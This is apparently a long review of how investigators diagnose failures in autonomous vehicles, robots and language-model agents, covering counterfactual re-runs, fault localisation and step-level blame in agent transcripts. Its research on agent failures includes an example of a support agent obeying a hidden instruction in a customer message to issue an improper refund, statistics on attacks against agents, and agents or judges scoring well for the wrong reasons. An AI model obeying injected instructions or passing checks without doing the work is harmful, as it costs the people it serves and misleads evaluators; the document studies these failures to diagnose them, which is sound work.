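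Explaining the simulated aircraft in these tests is much easier. Each has an explicit world model, so testers can look up what information it had at any moment. During development, the engineers also gave these aircraft a decision rule that can be written as a fairly simple formula, a polynomial in the aircraft's estimate of its situation. Someone who knows the formula can calculate which action a given estimate should produce, and so can use an observed action to narrow down the estimate. Inferring a system's estimate from its actions is much less promising when its decision rule is complicated or unknown.

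Georgia Tech Research Institute's *AVIA Provides Test, Evaluation for Autonomy Systems* (2016) describes a tool for testing an uncrewed ship that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was developing to follow submarines. AVIA connects the ship's real decision software to a simulated sea with a dozen or more other vessels. Testers can vary more than 45 factors, including the sensors, waves and traffic. In its first year, the project met its target of running a thousand one-hour scenarios in less than a day.

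AVIA can highlight runs with unusual results and automatically generate further runs to investigate them. To save time, it uses Latin hypercube sampling, which divides the range of each factor into slices and samples from every slice. The institute says this can shorten testing by a factor of ten.

The institute presents AVIA as an answer to the black-box problem, but the tool reads data from several "tap points" inside the software rather than inferring internal states from the ship's movements. It uses this data to assign a problem to the sensors, the perception or the choice of behaviour. A tester without tap points would have to guess which of these was responsible.

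The Georgia Tech Research Institute reports how fast AVIA runs, but not how often it assigns a problem to the right part of the software. Engineers could measure this by planting faults in known places and checking whether AVIA finds them.

### What vehicles have to record

The rules for vehicles on public roads require much less. American guidance from 2017 included data recording among 12 safety elements for automated vehicles, but the NTSB notes that developers did not have to follow the guidance.

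Many cars have an event data recorder, which stores data such as speed, braking and seat-belt use from around the time of a crash. US regulations specify what the recorder must store if a manufacturer installs one, and a December 2024 amendment lengthened the required pre-crash record from 5 seconds to 20. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for automated lane-keeping systems, requires a separate log of events, including when the automation switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre.

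Such records help establish how the car moved and whether a person or the software was driving. They need not include the objects the software detected or the paths it predicted. With only these data from Tempe, investigators would have known that the automation was on and that the car slowed a little before impact. They learned that the software kept reclassifying the pedestrian only from data that Uber had collected for its own development work.

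### Too much data and too few boundaries

Developers could record far more than the rules require, but Haugh and colleagues warn that "the measurements themselves are not the explanation". A complete description of the internal state is usually too complex to understand, while a small selection may leave out the cause of the failure. At 30 images per second each, the eleven cameras in the Uber car's driving system would have produced about 770,000 images during the 39-minute drive, not counting radar and lidar data or the software's internal calculations.

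Haugh and colleagues therefore recommend looking for the smallest set of measurements that is enough for an explanation. That set is hard to choose in advance. In Tempe, for example, a log that stored only each object's final classification would have contained "bicycle" but not the repeated changes in classification that caused the problem.

*End-to-end* systems, in which one neural network turns sensor data directly into driving commands, pose a more basic difficulty. Checking perception, reasoning and choice one at a time requires a record of what passes from one step to the next, but such a network may have no clear boundary between these steps.

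*What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?* (Tate, 2019) gives the example of PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that steers a car from camera images. PilotNet keeps no internal representation of the terrain, so engineers could record every number it computes during a drive and still find no list of objects or predicted paths to compare with the ground truth.

An analysis of which parts of the image most influenced PilotNet's steering found that the network made almost no use of the road surface and relied on features that indicate where the road is not. A network that steers by the edges of a road may have trouble where those edges are hidden. Tate wants testers to look for "the right behavior for the right reasons", but finding those reasons inside a trained network requires methods other than reading a log.

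Some end-to-end systems produce a list of detected objects along with their planned path, but the list may not reliably show what determined the path. UniAD and VAD, for example, planned nearly the same paths on AETHER's rebuilt images as on real ones, even though they detected objects less well on the rebuilt images. The objects they missed may have been irrelevant to the route, or the planning may have used information that never appeared in the list. A recording of the list and the path would not be enough to tell which explanation is correct.

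## Can re-running an event with one thing changed identify its cause?

An investigator can test whether a car's planned path depended on a parked van by removing the van from the simulated street and running the event again. If the car still plans the same path, the van made no difference. This is a *counterfactual re-run*, which repeats an event with one thing changed to see whether the outcome changes. It applies the but-for test and can work without access to the software's internals.

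### The basic procedure

Suppose a simulated car has hit a cyclist. The investigator would proceed roughly as follows.

1. Replay the event several times and count how often the car hits the cyclist.
2. Change one factor. It can be outside the car, such as another vehicle or the weather, or inside it, such as a setting or the output of one software module.
3. Run the changed event as many times as the original and compare the collision rates.
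4. Undo parts of the change one at a time, and keep the smallest change that still removes the failure.

Each change needs several re-runs because many simulators give different results when the same run is repeated. If the original crash happens in six runs out of ten, a change that does nothing has a 40% chance of seeming to prevent it in a single re-run. An automatic search that tried 300 useless changes once each would count about 120 of them as successes. If it ran each change four times and accepted only those with no crash in any run, it would accept about eight.

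The procedure comes from *delta debugging*, which the computer scientist Andreas Zeller developed for ordinary software in the late 1990s. Suppose a web page crashes a browser. The algorithm cuts the page in half and loads each half. If one half still causes the crash, the algorithm discards the other and cuts again. If neither half does, it tries removing smaller pieces from the whole page. It stops when removing any single remaining piece makes the crash disappear. Zeller and Ralf Hildebrandt reported in 2002 that an 896-line page had crashed the Mozilla browser and that the method had reduced it to the one line responsible.

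Changing only one thing is harder in traffic than on a web page. Deleting a line of text leaves the other lines unchanged, but deleting a lorry lets the vehicles behind it drive on, and the test car may then arrive at a different speed. Stopping the car from moving at all would also trivially prevent almost any crash. Methods for vehicles therefore require the drive to stay nearly the same until the last few seconds.

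### A red truck in a roundabout

*ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that changes first the surroundings and then the car's settings. In the paper's main example, the open-source driving system LAV stopped abruptly in the middle of a roundabout with a red truck ahead, and another vehicle could have hit it from behind. LAV uses a neural network to estimate the probability that the car should brake for a red light or a hazard, and it brakes whenever the estimate exceeds 0.1. The estimate had risen to about 0.2, apparently because the truck looked somewhat like a red light.

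ROCAS replays the accident and varies the surroundings, including the position, speed and colour of other vehicles, the traffic lights, the buildings and the weather. It searches for the smallest change that prevents the accident, using a genetic algorithm that repeatedly combines and alters the most promising attempts. The algorithm prioritises objects that are close to the car and in front of it. In the roundabout case, removing the truck prevented the accident.

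The search produces two similar runs, one with the accident and one without. ROCAS compares the messages that the software modules sent one another in each run. It gives every pair of messages a difference score from 0 to 1. For example, two simple messages with four fields each score 0.25 if they differ in one field. Since any two runs differ a little, ROCAS looks for sudden jumps in the score. It then works backwards from the steering and braking commands to find the module whose messages diverged first.

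Finally, ROCAS restores the original surroundings and changes only the settings of that module. When it raised LAV's braking threshold, the car drove through the roundabout despite the truck. Changing the maximum speed made no difference. In Apollo, a driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, narrowing the search to one module excluded, on average, about 86% of the 1,114 settings. Without that step, the search found no responsible setting within 12 hours.

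The meaning of such a result depends on which alternatives the investigator tried. Removing the truck also uncovers the road behind it, so the re-run shows that the truck mattered but not that its colour did. Repainting it blue would be a better test of the red-light explanation. Some factors are impossible to vary alone, even in a simulator. For example, moving the sun to remove glare also moves every shadow.

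A change that prevents an accident may explain little about it. In another accident, Apollo hit a car moving at 0.98 m/s because it treated anything slower than 0.99 m/s as stationary. ROCAS could prevent the collision by speeding the other car up to 1.2 m/s or by lowering Apollo's threshold to 0.50 m/s. Both changes pass the but-for test, but neither establishes what the threshold should be. With the threshold at 0.50 m/s, Apollo would presumably still treat a car moving at 0.4 m/s as stationary.

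A change can also prevent an accident without fixing the fault that caused it. In one type of accident, LAV stopped for a traffic light that applied to a different direction. ROCAS prevented this by raising the braking threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. LAV would still confuse the two lights, and it might now drive through a real red light if its network's confidence were 90% or lower. Feng and colleagues tested the new settings on 200 slightly altered versions of the original runs, and the car completed more of its missions than before. This is somewhat reassuring, but variations on a mistaken stop may include few real red lights. The researchers also caution that ROCAS can help fine-tune a setting but not fix the underlying problem, and that a person still has to work out why the setting mattered.

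### Searching through many obstacles

Finding the smallest change takes many re-runs when many objects could have mattered. To reduce that number, Yaacov and colleagues, who studied crashes on obstacle tracks, first estimate which obstacles are most responsible. Their algorithm removes random sets of obstacles in 50 trial runs. If removing a set prevents the crash, and the set contains no smaller set that also works, each obstacle in it scores an equal share of responsibility, such as 1/2 in a pair. The algorithm then removes obstacles in order of their scores until the crash no longer happens, and puts back any that it did not need to remove.

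With 19 obstacles, this reduced the average number of runs from the exhaustive search's 3,169 to 2,305 on the most demanding track, and from 286 to 110 on the easiest. The reduction was smaller in MetaDrive, a more detailed simulator. On one curved track there, the average fell only from 340 to 324, because the trial runs offset most of the reduction from the better ordering.

The method treats the car's neural network as a black box, so a developer learns which obstacles to move to prevent a crash, but not how the network responded to them.

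### Replacing one module's output

An investigator can test a module inside the software by replacing its output with a correct one and running the event again. Deleting the output would not work, because the next module needs it as input. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that makes this replacement in simulation. The simulator holds the exact position and speed of every object, so it can supply what a perfect perception module would have reported. If the car then drives safely, the real module's output contributed to the failure. The tool can narrow the search from hundreds of messages to one, usually within 20 minutes.

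Wan and colleagues use the Tempe crash to show which questions such a tool should answer. They ask what would have happened if the perception software had classified the pedestrian correctly, or if the prediction software had always predicted her path correctly. On the NTSB's account, the car would probably have reacted sooner in either case, so an engineer cannot tell from the test alone which module to repair. Uber's fix was to keep the pedestrian's earlier positions, which changed how the two modules worked together.

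A perfect output may also be an unfair standard. If thick fog hides a pedestrian until the last second, a re-run with perfect perception will avoid the crash, and the method will identify the perception module as the cause even though no camera could have seen her in time. The best output the sensors allow would be a fairer standard, but it is much harder to define.

A warehouse robot may fail to deliver a package because its software is faulty or because a new pallet blocks every route. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, a tool that separates these cases. AIProbe varies the surroundings and the task, then gives each task to a separate planner that tries sequences of actions in simulation. When the agent fails, AIProbe attributes the failure to the agent if the planner found a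 safe solution, and to the task if it found none.

One of their tests uses a grid in which the agent must reach a goal without stepping into lava. About 6,800 of the 10,000 generated tasks were impossible. The agent completed all the others when it had an accurate model of the grid. A tester who counted only failures would therefore have wrongly blamed the agent for the impossible tasks. When the researchers removed the lava from the agent's model, it failed about 2,140 of the solvable tasks.

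AIProbe does not identify the defect, and its failure counts would be a poor guide to it. The agent failed the same number of lava tasks when the researchers instead removed the penalty for stepping into lava, and again when they planted both defects. In an aircraft collision-avoidance task, the versions with planted defects made 96 to 125 errors, fewer than the standard version's 263. The planner also has an advantage over the agent because it can test a move in the simulator and go back if the result is bad. A task that the planner can solve may still be too hard for a robot that sees only part of the scene.

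### When two causes interact

Most of these methods look for a small change that removes the failure. This can mislead an investigator when two factors are harmless separately but dangerous together. Suppose a simulated car has these collision rates in a particular scene:

| | Processor on time | Processor delayed |
|---|---|---|
| **No glare** | 2% | 12% |
| **Glare** | 10% | 70% |

An investigator who starts from normal conditions and introduces one factor at a time will find that glare adds 8 percentage points and the delay adds 10. Together they add 68 points, 50 more than the sum of their separate effects. Perhaps glare makes the software detect a pedestrian late, and the delay then uses up the time left to brake.

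Starting from the accident gives a different result. Removing the glare lowers the collision rate by 58 points, and removing the delay lowers it by 60, for a total of 118. Each figure is correct for the change it measures, but neither this pair nor the earlier one adds up to the 68-point rise that the investigator wants to explain.

*Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the gains of cooperation among players in a game, do add up. The method adds the factors in every possible order and averages what each one contributes:

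- Glare adds 8 points if it comes first and 58 if it comes second, so its share is (8 + 58) / 2 = 33 points.
- The delay adds 10 points if it comes first and 60 if it comes second, so its share is (10 + 60) / 2 = 35 points.

Each factor thus receives its separate effect plus half of the 50 points that the two produce only together. The equal split is a convention that no measurement could confirm. The shares also don't predict the effect of a repair. Fixing the delay would lower the collision rate in glare by 60 points, although the delay's share is only 35. An engineer deciding what to repair should therefore use the removal figures. Shapley values are more useful for reporting how much each of several factors contributed overall.

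Testing combinations of factors also requires many simulations. Ten factors that are each either present or absent have 1,024 combinations, and each combination needs repeated runs. A few dozen runs per condition would be enough to distinguish a collision rate of 12% from one of 70%, but reliably distinguishing 10% from 12% would take nearly 4,000 runs per condition.

### A similar failure with a different cause

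If the car still crashes after a change, the second crash may have a different cause, and an investigator could wrongly conclude that the change made no difference. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Bug2Scenario*, studied how often the cause differs when testers make variants of a known failure. They began with failures of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulation. A language model described the likely mechanism of each failure and proposed changes to the traffic, route or weather that should preserve that mechanism. Fixed rules turned the proposals into scenarios that the simulator could run.

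In one original failure, the car collided with another road user in its path. A language model given only a summary of the scene and the type of violation produced a variant in which the car ran a red light instead. A variant based on the failure's mechanism reproduced the collision.

In the main comparison, Cao and colleagues ran 180 variants of 30 failures. Of these variants, 94 led to some violation, but reviewers could confirm the original mechanism in only 65. When the language models weren't given a description of the mechanism, they preserved it in 53 of 180 variants, a difference that could be due to chance. When reviewers included partial matches, the difference was significant, at 99 variants with the description and 80 without it.

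"Mechanism" here means how the vehicles interacted, for example that another vehicle blocked the car's route and the car did not slow down. Two runs could have the same mechanism even if the car failed to detect the blocking vehicle in one and misjudged its path in the other.

The definition of the failure also affects what counts as preventing it. Yaacov and colleagues count a crash as prevented if the car no longer hits the same obstacle, even if it hits a different one. This is reasonable for explaining a particular crash, but not for getting the car through safely.

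### Working from the recording alone

Sometimes nobody can rebuild an event well enough to re-run it, or there are too many events to try. *ACAV* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) analyses the recording instead. It first cuts out the parts unrelated to the accident, which in one example shortens the recording from 17 seconds to 4. It then checks the software's predictions of what other vehicles would do against what they did later in the recording.

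ACAV checks for five kinds of error. The software may have ignored a relevant vehicle, predicted the wrong path for it, made a risky decision such as overtaking at a junction, or planned an unsafe speed. The car may also have failed to follow a safe plan, for instance because it skidded. In tests on Apollo, ACAV found at least one of these errors in 103 of 110 simulated accidents, and the other seven were light scrapes.

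All 103 accidents happened in rain or snow, and ACAV listed loss of control in every one. Skidding may have caused some of these accidents and made no difference in others. A recording cannot show which ones it caused, but re-running each accident on a dry road could.

Interacting causes are also a problem here. To test ACAV, Sun and colleagues planted faults in Apollo and counted an error as the main cause if it lasted much longer than the others. Duration is a doubtful measure of importance, since a brief error at the wrong moment can cause a crash. ACAV failed to identify the planted cause in 142 recordings, and 105 of these contained two or three closely related errors.

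Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, try to trace a failure from the recording to the faulty code. In one real bug, Apollo stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle although it had room to overtake, because its prediction module wrongly predicted that the vehicle would get in the way. The fault was in a single condition in that module's more than 29,000 lines of code. A filter meant to stop the software from predicting lane changes by vehicles close to the car also discarded other, more likely paths.

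The HINT system uses language models to identify the responsible module, then compares what each step should do, according to the documentation, with what the code does. A search through Apollo's settings could have misidentified the cause here. The filter applies only within an adjustable distance, so setting that distance to zero would probably have let the car overtake, but only by switching the filter off. The faulty condition would have stayed in the code.

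A method for Volvo's driverless mining trucks also works without re-runs. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts it with ROCAS and with DiaVio, a tool that diagnoses safety violations found in simulated tests. ROCAS and DiaVio both need a scenario they can replay, whereas a truck investigation often starts with only a short fault report and one recording of several gigabytes.

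The method first reduces the recording to a timeline. Several language-model agents then look for causes separately, each in a different way, such as building a tree of possible faults or tracing the code. If the person who filed the report suspected a cause, only one agent receives that information, so that it does not bias the others. Explanations that several agents reach independently rank higher.

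In one case, a truck was supposed to stop at a ramp edge that marked a forbidden drop, but it sometimes drove onto the edge. The truck had briefly exceeded a speed above which its software stopped looking for undrivable ground, so the edge disappeared from its world model. The person who reported the fault blamed the speed control, and a single agent that had read the report repeated this mistake in all three of its suggestions. The group of agents found the right explanation but ranked it third.

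Such explanations remain untested without re-runs. Two Volvo engineers who knew the actual repairs judged the results for 12 incidents. One accepted at least one of the top three explanations in nine incidents, while the other did so in only four. In three incidents, the method identified the right file or module, but neither engineer accepted its explanation of what went wrong. A ranked list of explanations could help engineers decide which re-runs to try first when a simulator is available.

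### Tests on known faults

Researchers can test all these methods on failures whose cause they already know, either because they planted the fault or because developers have since fixed it.

| Method | Known faults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ROCAS (Feng and colleagues) | 144 simulated accidents from earlier studies, in 12 types | Found a responsible setting for 10 types |
| Output replacement (Wan and colleagues) | Real bugs and planted faults | Named the right module and message for every real bug, and the right message in over 98% of cases overall |
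| ACAV (Sun and colleagues) | 1,206 accidents from eight planted faults | Correct for 96% of accidents from prediction faults and 86% from planning faults |
| HINT (Zheng and colleagues) | Real and planted faults in Apollo | Faulty section of code among its top five suggestions for 78% of real bugs |
| Separate agents (Seegers and colleagues) | 12 past truck incidents | Faulty file in the top three explanations for 10 incidents, against 8 for a single agent |

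The percentages are not comparable, because finding the right module is much easier than finding the right piece of code. ROCAS failed on two types of accident. In one, another vehicle hit the stationary car from the side or from behind. In the other, the car had no possible route to its destination and wandered into a kerb or plants. No setting was at fault, because the software had no function for handling these situations.

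Planted faults tend to be simpler than real ones. In the ACAV test, one planted fault made Apollo ignore every road user it detected, and another made it overtake any vehicle nearby. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their planted faults do not reflect real ones, although they say the resulting accidents are similar.

The main evidence on real faults comes from Joshua Garcia and colleagues, who sorted 499 bugs in Apollo and Autoware into 13 root causes in *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (2020). More than half were incorrect algorithms or configurations, and they often involved more than 20 lines of code. Seegers and colleagues also cite a study of 221 bugs in robot software, where failures often involved several communicating components even when the repair was in a single file. According to Zheng and colleagues, faults in driving software rarely crash the program itself,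 and the planning module is the main source of failures. A method that does well on one permanently broken function may therefore do worse on a fault that appears only when several modules interact. ROCAS is also limited because it changes only settings. If an algorithm is wrong, there may be no setting that corrects it, or only one that hides the error.

Feng and colleagues used accidents that had happened in simulators, since companies rarely release data on real ones. Simulated accidents are easier to replay because the simulator can reproduce everything that mattered in the original event. With a real crash, the investigator might reconstruct a wet road as dry or leave out a reflection. Changing one thing could then prevent the simulated crash even though it would not have prevented the real one.

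Finally, ROCAS can trace the unnecessary stop to a module or a setting only if the software has separate modules. In an end-to-end system, it could still identify the red truck as the trigger.

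## Which step made a language-model agent fail?

A language-model agent leaves a readable *transcript* of the messages the model wrote, the commands it ran and the results it received, but the transcript's length can make it hard to find the step that caused a failure. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 failed runs that average 156 steps. In one run, several agents planned a trip together. At step 73, the accommodation agent recorded nightly prices as if they covered both nights, and the other agents built the plan on those prices. A later check corrected an arithmetic error in the food and activity budget but not the lodging price, and the plan failed.

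An investigator of such a run looks for the *decisive error*, the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success:

t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t makes the run succeed

Steps before t stay the same, and the agent redoes all later steps. This applies the but-for test to each step in turn.

### What the score leaves out

A benchmark marks each run as a pass or a fail and reports the share of passes, but not where a failed run went wrong. Often there is no error message either. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied agents that handle requests from simulated airline and shop customers in the τ-bench benchmark. Many of the failed agents stopped early and wrote a fluent reply.

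The oracle in τ-bench compares the final state of the customer database with the correct one and does not check the conversation, so an agent can pass for the wrong reason. Suppose an airline's rules forbid a change that a customer wants, so the booking should stay as it is. An agent that checks the rules and refuses will pass, but so will one that gives up without checking them. Naagarajan and Streif note that a successful run can end with the same polite hand-off to a human as a failed one.

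Researchers who read transcripts have found that passing runs often contain faults. MAST, a 2025 catalogue of 14 kinds of agent failure, is based on 150 transcripts. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) quotes its finding that verification failures "appear frequently even in successful runs". An agent that doesn't check its work properly can still pass when its first attempt happens to be right, and its score then looks the same as a careful agent's.

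A run can also fail through no fault of the agent. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) examined 100 failed runs on a tool-use benchmark and excluded 12 in which something other than the agent's behaviour had caused the failure. People seem able to make this distinction reliably. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, a study of a software-engineering benchmark, annotators reached an agreement score of 0.93 on the kind of fault behind a failure, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The best AI system, which could run code and tests in a copy of the environment, scored 0.83. Weaker models too often attributed the agent's mistakes to the task.

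### Asking a model to name the step

Finding the exact step is much harder. The first benchmark for it, Who&When, appeared in 2025 with 184 failed runs by teams of agents, averaging 22 steps each. Software assembled the team in 126 runs, and people designed it in the other 58. Annotators read each run and labelled the responsible agent and the decisive error.

The benchmark then tests a *judge*, a language model that reads the transcript and tries to give the same answers. The judge can read everything at once, go through the steps in order until it finds an error, or repeatedly narrow the transcript to the half that seems to contain the error. In the original tests, the best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of runs, and the best for naming the step in 14.2%.

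The labels themselves depend on judgement. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which follows Who&When's annotation practice, explains that annotators estimate from the transcript what would have happened if a step had been corrected, without having to carry out the correction.

*AgenTracer* (2025) labeled more than 2,000 failed runs in two other ways. It replayed failures with a corrected action to see which correction worked, and it corrupted successful runs at a known step. It then used the data to train a fairly small model, with 8 billion parameters. *AgenTracer* reports that this model outscored Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet by up to 18% on Who&When.

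*Who&When Pro*, from July 2026, extends the second approach to 12,326 failed runs. Its software replays a successful run exactly up to a chosen step, injects a mistake there and lets the agent continue, so the position of the mistake is certain. Scores are also higher than on the original benchmark. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 each found the faulty step 56% to 59% of the time on 311 runs of a text game.

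*Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a method that works mostly without step labels. It relies on the fact that most steps are ordinary, even in a failed run. An open-weight model reads many failed runs, and the method finds the patterns in the model's activations that the steps usually share. A step that fits these patterns poorly gets a high error score.

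The step that looks worst is often a consequence of the decisive error. In one Who&When run, an agent clicked the wrong link at step 12, landed on an irrelevant page and spent the later steps on failed attempts to recover. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues therefore pass some of the blame backwards. They use the model's attention, which indicates how much it draws on each earlier step when reading a later one:

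final score = own score + γ × (weighted average of the later steps' scores)

The average gives more weight to later steps that depend heavily on the step in question. γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much blame moves back. The table compares the method with ErrorProbe, the strongest GPT-4o judge tested.

| Failed runs | ErrorProbe with GPT-4o | Method without step labels |
|---|---|---|
| Who&When, teams assembled by software | 38.6% | 47.6% |
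| Who&When, team designed by people | 21.8% | 34.5% |
| CORRECT-Error | 59.5% | 61.8% |
| TraceElephant, first agent system | 27.1% | 35.7% |
| TraceElephant, second agent system | 28.3% | 23.2% |

Some of these test sets are tiny. The second row covers about 29 runs, so 34.5% means ten correct answers. The method still needs some labels, because Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues used a fifth of the labelled runs to choose settings such as γ.

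Results are much worse on long runs with natural failures. Zhang and colleagues tested five existing methods using the same language model. It found the exact step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When runs but in only 3% to 13% of Zhang and colleagues' much longer runs. The tasks also differ, so length may not be the only reason. Their new method first shortlists suspicious steps, then checks whether each error was already present in the instructions the agent received. It found the exact step in 24.1% of runs and came within five steps in 37.4%.

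### Right answers without a diagnosis

A judge, like an agent, can score well for the wrong reason. In the text-game runs from Who&When Pro, the agent's recorded reasoning stopped right after the planted mistake in 310 of 311 cases, a side effect of how the software injected the mistake. So a rule that names the last step with any reasoning is right 99.7% of the time, even though it ignores what the reasoning says. Xu and Gao also trained a simple classifier that scores each step by its words alone, without seeing the task or the other steps, and it was right every time.

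Xu and Gao then trained two small language models on the labels, and both scored at least 99.7%. To test what the models had learned, they added plausible reasoning to the steps after the mistake, without moving the mistake. The trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. The scores of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had not been trained on the labels, fell by at most 9. So their scores of just under 60% are better evidence that a model is diagnosing the failure than the trained models' near-perfect scores.

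Planted mistakes may also be easier to recognise than natural ones. On AFTraj, a benchmark with both kinds, a similar word classifier and GPT-4.1 each found 50.3% of the errors. The classifier found 66% of the planted errors but only 20% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% and 55%. The comparison is imperfect because all the coding failures were planted and most of the natural failures came from other tasks. Still, with a different mixture of planted and natural errors, one method would have scored higher than the other. Planting an error makes its position certain, but a developer debugging natural failures should give more weight to scores on those.

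### Changing a step and letting the run continue

Even a perfect reader can only infer what would have happened if a step had been different. Some researchers therefore change the step and run the agent again. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, treats a run as a causal graph. At step k, the agent is in a state s, made up of its instructions, its available tools and all the messages so far. The model draws an action a at random from the actions it might take in that state. A tool returns a result o, which becomes part of the next state. At the end, a rule supplied by the user scores the outcome. The procedure for each step is then:

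1. Keep every step before k exactly as it was.
2. Ask the same model to choose the action at step k again, from the same state.
3. Let the agent continue to the end.
4. Repeat this many times and count the bad outcomes.
5. Compare their share with the original run, and calculate a confidence interval for the difference.

In Shah's example, a customer-support agent receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund, issues it and writes a confirmation. The call that issues the refund causes the harm, but it only carries out the previous decision. Suppose the model would grant the refund 60% of the time if it made that decision again.

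| Step chosen again | Runs with an improper refund | Change from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the order | 60% | −40 points |
| 2. Decide on the refund | 60% | −40 points |
| 3. Issue the refund | 100% | 0 |
| 4. Write the confirmation | 100% | 0 |

Looking up the order in step 1 seems to matter as much as the decision in step 2 only because a run restarted at step 1 goes through step 2 again, giving the model another chance to refuse. Any harmless step before the decision would show the same effect. Shah therefore selects the *point of commitment*, the latest step at which choosing again still changes the outcome by more than chance would explain. In this example, that is step 2.

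Shah's rule solves the problem in this example, but it can pick a different step from Who&When's definition. Who&When defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would help. Shah's point of commitment is the latest step at which the agent could still have avoided failure. Suppose that, in the failed trip, a checking agent at step 120 had a 30% chance of noticing the wrong price. Who&When's definition picks step 73, where the error began, while Shah's rule picks step 120, where the checking agent missed it.

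Having the model choose again also can't reveal a mistake that it makes every time. If the model always obeyed the hidden instruction, all four rows would show 100% and no step would appear to matter. The investigator would have to force a different action or remove the instruction from the message. *Causal Agent Replay* supports both, and it also supports editing earlier messages and switching to another model partway through.

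Shah has checked the method only on small artificial models with a known cause. In one, the middle of three steps determined the outcome, and the method identified that step. In another, the outcome was bad only if two steps both went wrong, and Shapley values divided the blame almost equally between them, at 0.44 and 0.45. These tests show that the calculations work, but not how often the method finds the cause of a real agent's failure.

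*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a step caused a failure by replacing it with a better one. For each step of a failed run, a language model proposes three small corrections. The software inserts each correction and works out the rest of the run. If any of the three leads to success, the step counts as responsible. This method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (43%) on mathematics, programming and two kinds of web research.

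Only the programming tasks involved re-executing the corrected run. On the other three benchmarks, which supplied 354 of the 555 repairs, a model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded. The published counts for the programming tasks are also inconsistent, since the 523 passes and 488 failures add up to 1,011, but there were only 947 tasks. On these tasks, simply asking the model to revise its answer repaired 80% of failures, compared with 41% for CausalFlow, although it changed more of the text.

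A successful repair doesn't prove that the step was the decisive error either. Replacing the last step of a calculation with the right answer would turn failure into success even if the mistake came earlier. An agent that behaves randomly might also have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction, and CausalFlow's score doesn't account for that possibility.

DoVer, which Bonagiri and colleagues consider the closest method to theirs, is designed for teams in which one agent directs the others. It splits the transcript at the points where the team made a new plan. A language model reads the log and suggests what went wrong, and DoVer tests the suggestion by editing a plan or message at a saved point and letting the team continue from there. DoVer runs fewer experiments than CausalFlow, which tries every step, but it can miss the cause if none of the model's guesses includes it. It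 also needs software that can save and restore the whole team's state, whereas CausalFlow works with the log of a single agent.

### Must blame rest on an experiment?

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that showing an agent failed because of something in its history, such as an accumulation of earlier errors, requires intervening in the run. They want researchers to freeze the run at a point in the middle, change only what the agent sees of its past, and let it continue, because a label from a finished transcript can't show whether something caused the failure or merely occurred alongside it.

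A researcher can repair the errors in the history, replace it with harmless text of the same length, insert an error that never happened, or attribute the same words to a different source. In an experiment of the last kind, researchers moved a wrong claim from a model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. Its content was identical, so the change of source must have made the difference.

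Labels can mislead, as Pakhomov and Nijkamp illustrated by analysing a collection of attacks on agents. Of 9,199 successful attacks, 84.9% had reached the agent through the response of an online service, but 84.6% of the labelled tasks had delivered the attack that way. The high share among successful attacks therefore does not show that service responses are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02. The data are compatible with service responses being either more or less dangerous than local files.

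Pakhomov and Nijkamp also tested whether restoring a saved state reproduces the original run. They saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools failed at random, and continued each with a fixed script instead of a model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the computer's sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

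They propose a reporting standard with two requirements:

- **Evidence from an intervention.** Anyone who blames an agent's history should show what happened when they changed it, or use a method that others have validated on cases with such evidence.
- **A replay certificate.** They should report how often a restored run agreed with the original when nobody edited the history.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp found several methods that re-run agents, including *Causal Agent Replay* and DoVer, but none that reports such a measured certificate.

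The logical point seems right, and allowing a validated method keeps the standard practical, because a judge that reliably agreed with experiments could qualify. It is less clear how much the certificate matters in practice. In the fixed-script test, the final verdict was the same in every condition, and nobody has measured whether such small differences change what a real model does.

Changing only the transcript can also create an impossible situation. Suppose an agent deleted a file, and a researcher edits the transcript to remove the deletion. The agent then continues from a transcript in which the file still exists, but the file is gone. To measure the full effect of the deletion, the researcher has to restart the run from before the deletion or restore the file as well.

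### Randomness, changing tools and cost

Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Setting the *temperature* to zero, which makes the model always take the most probable word, doesn't fully remove the variation. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly alter the result. A company's servers process requests in groups of varying size, which changes that order. When two words have almost equal probabilities, this may change which one the model picks, and the agent then acts differently from that point on. Shah found that a model on a local computer, handling one request at a time with a fixed random seed, produced exactly the same output each time. With a hosted model, an investigator has to compare many runs with many others.

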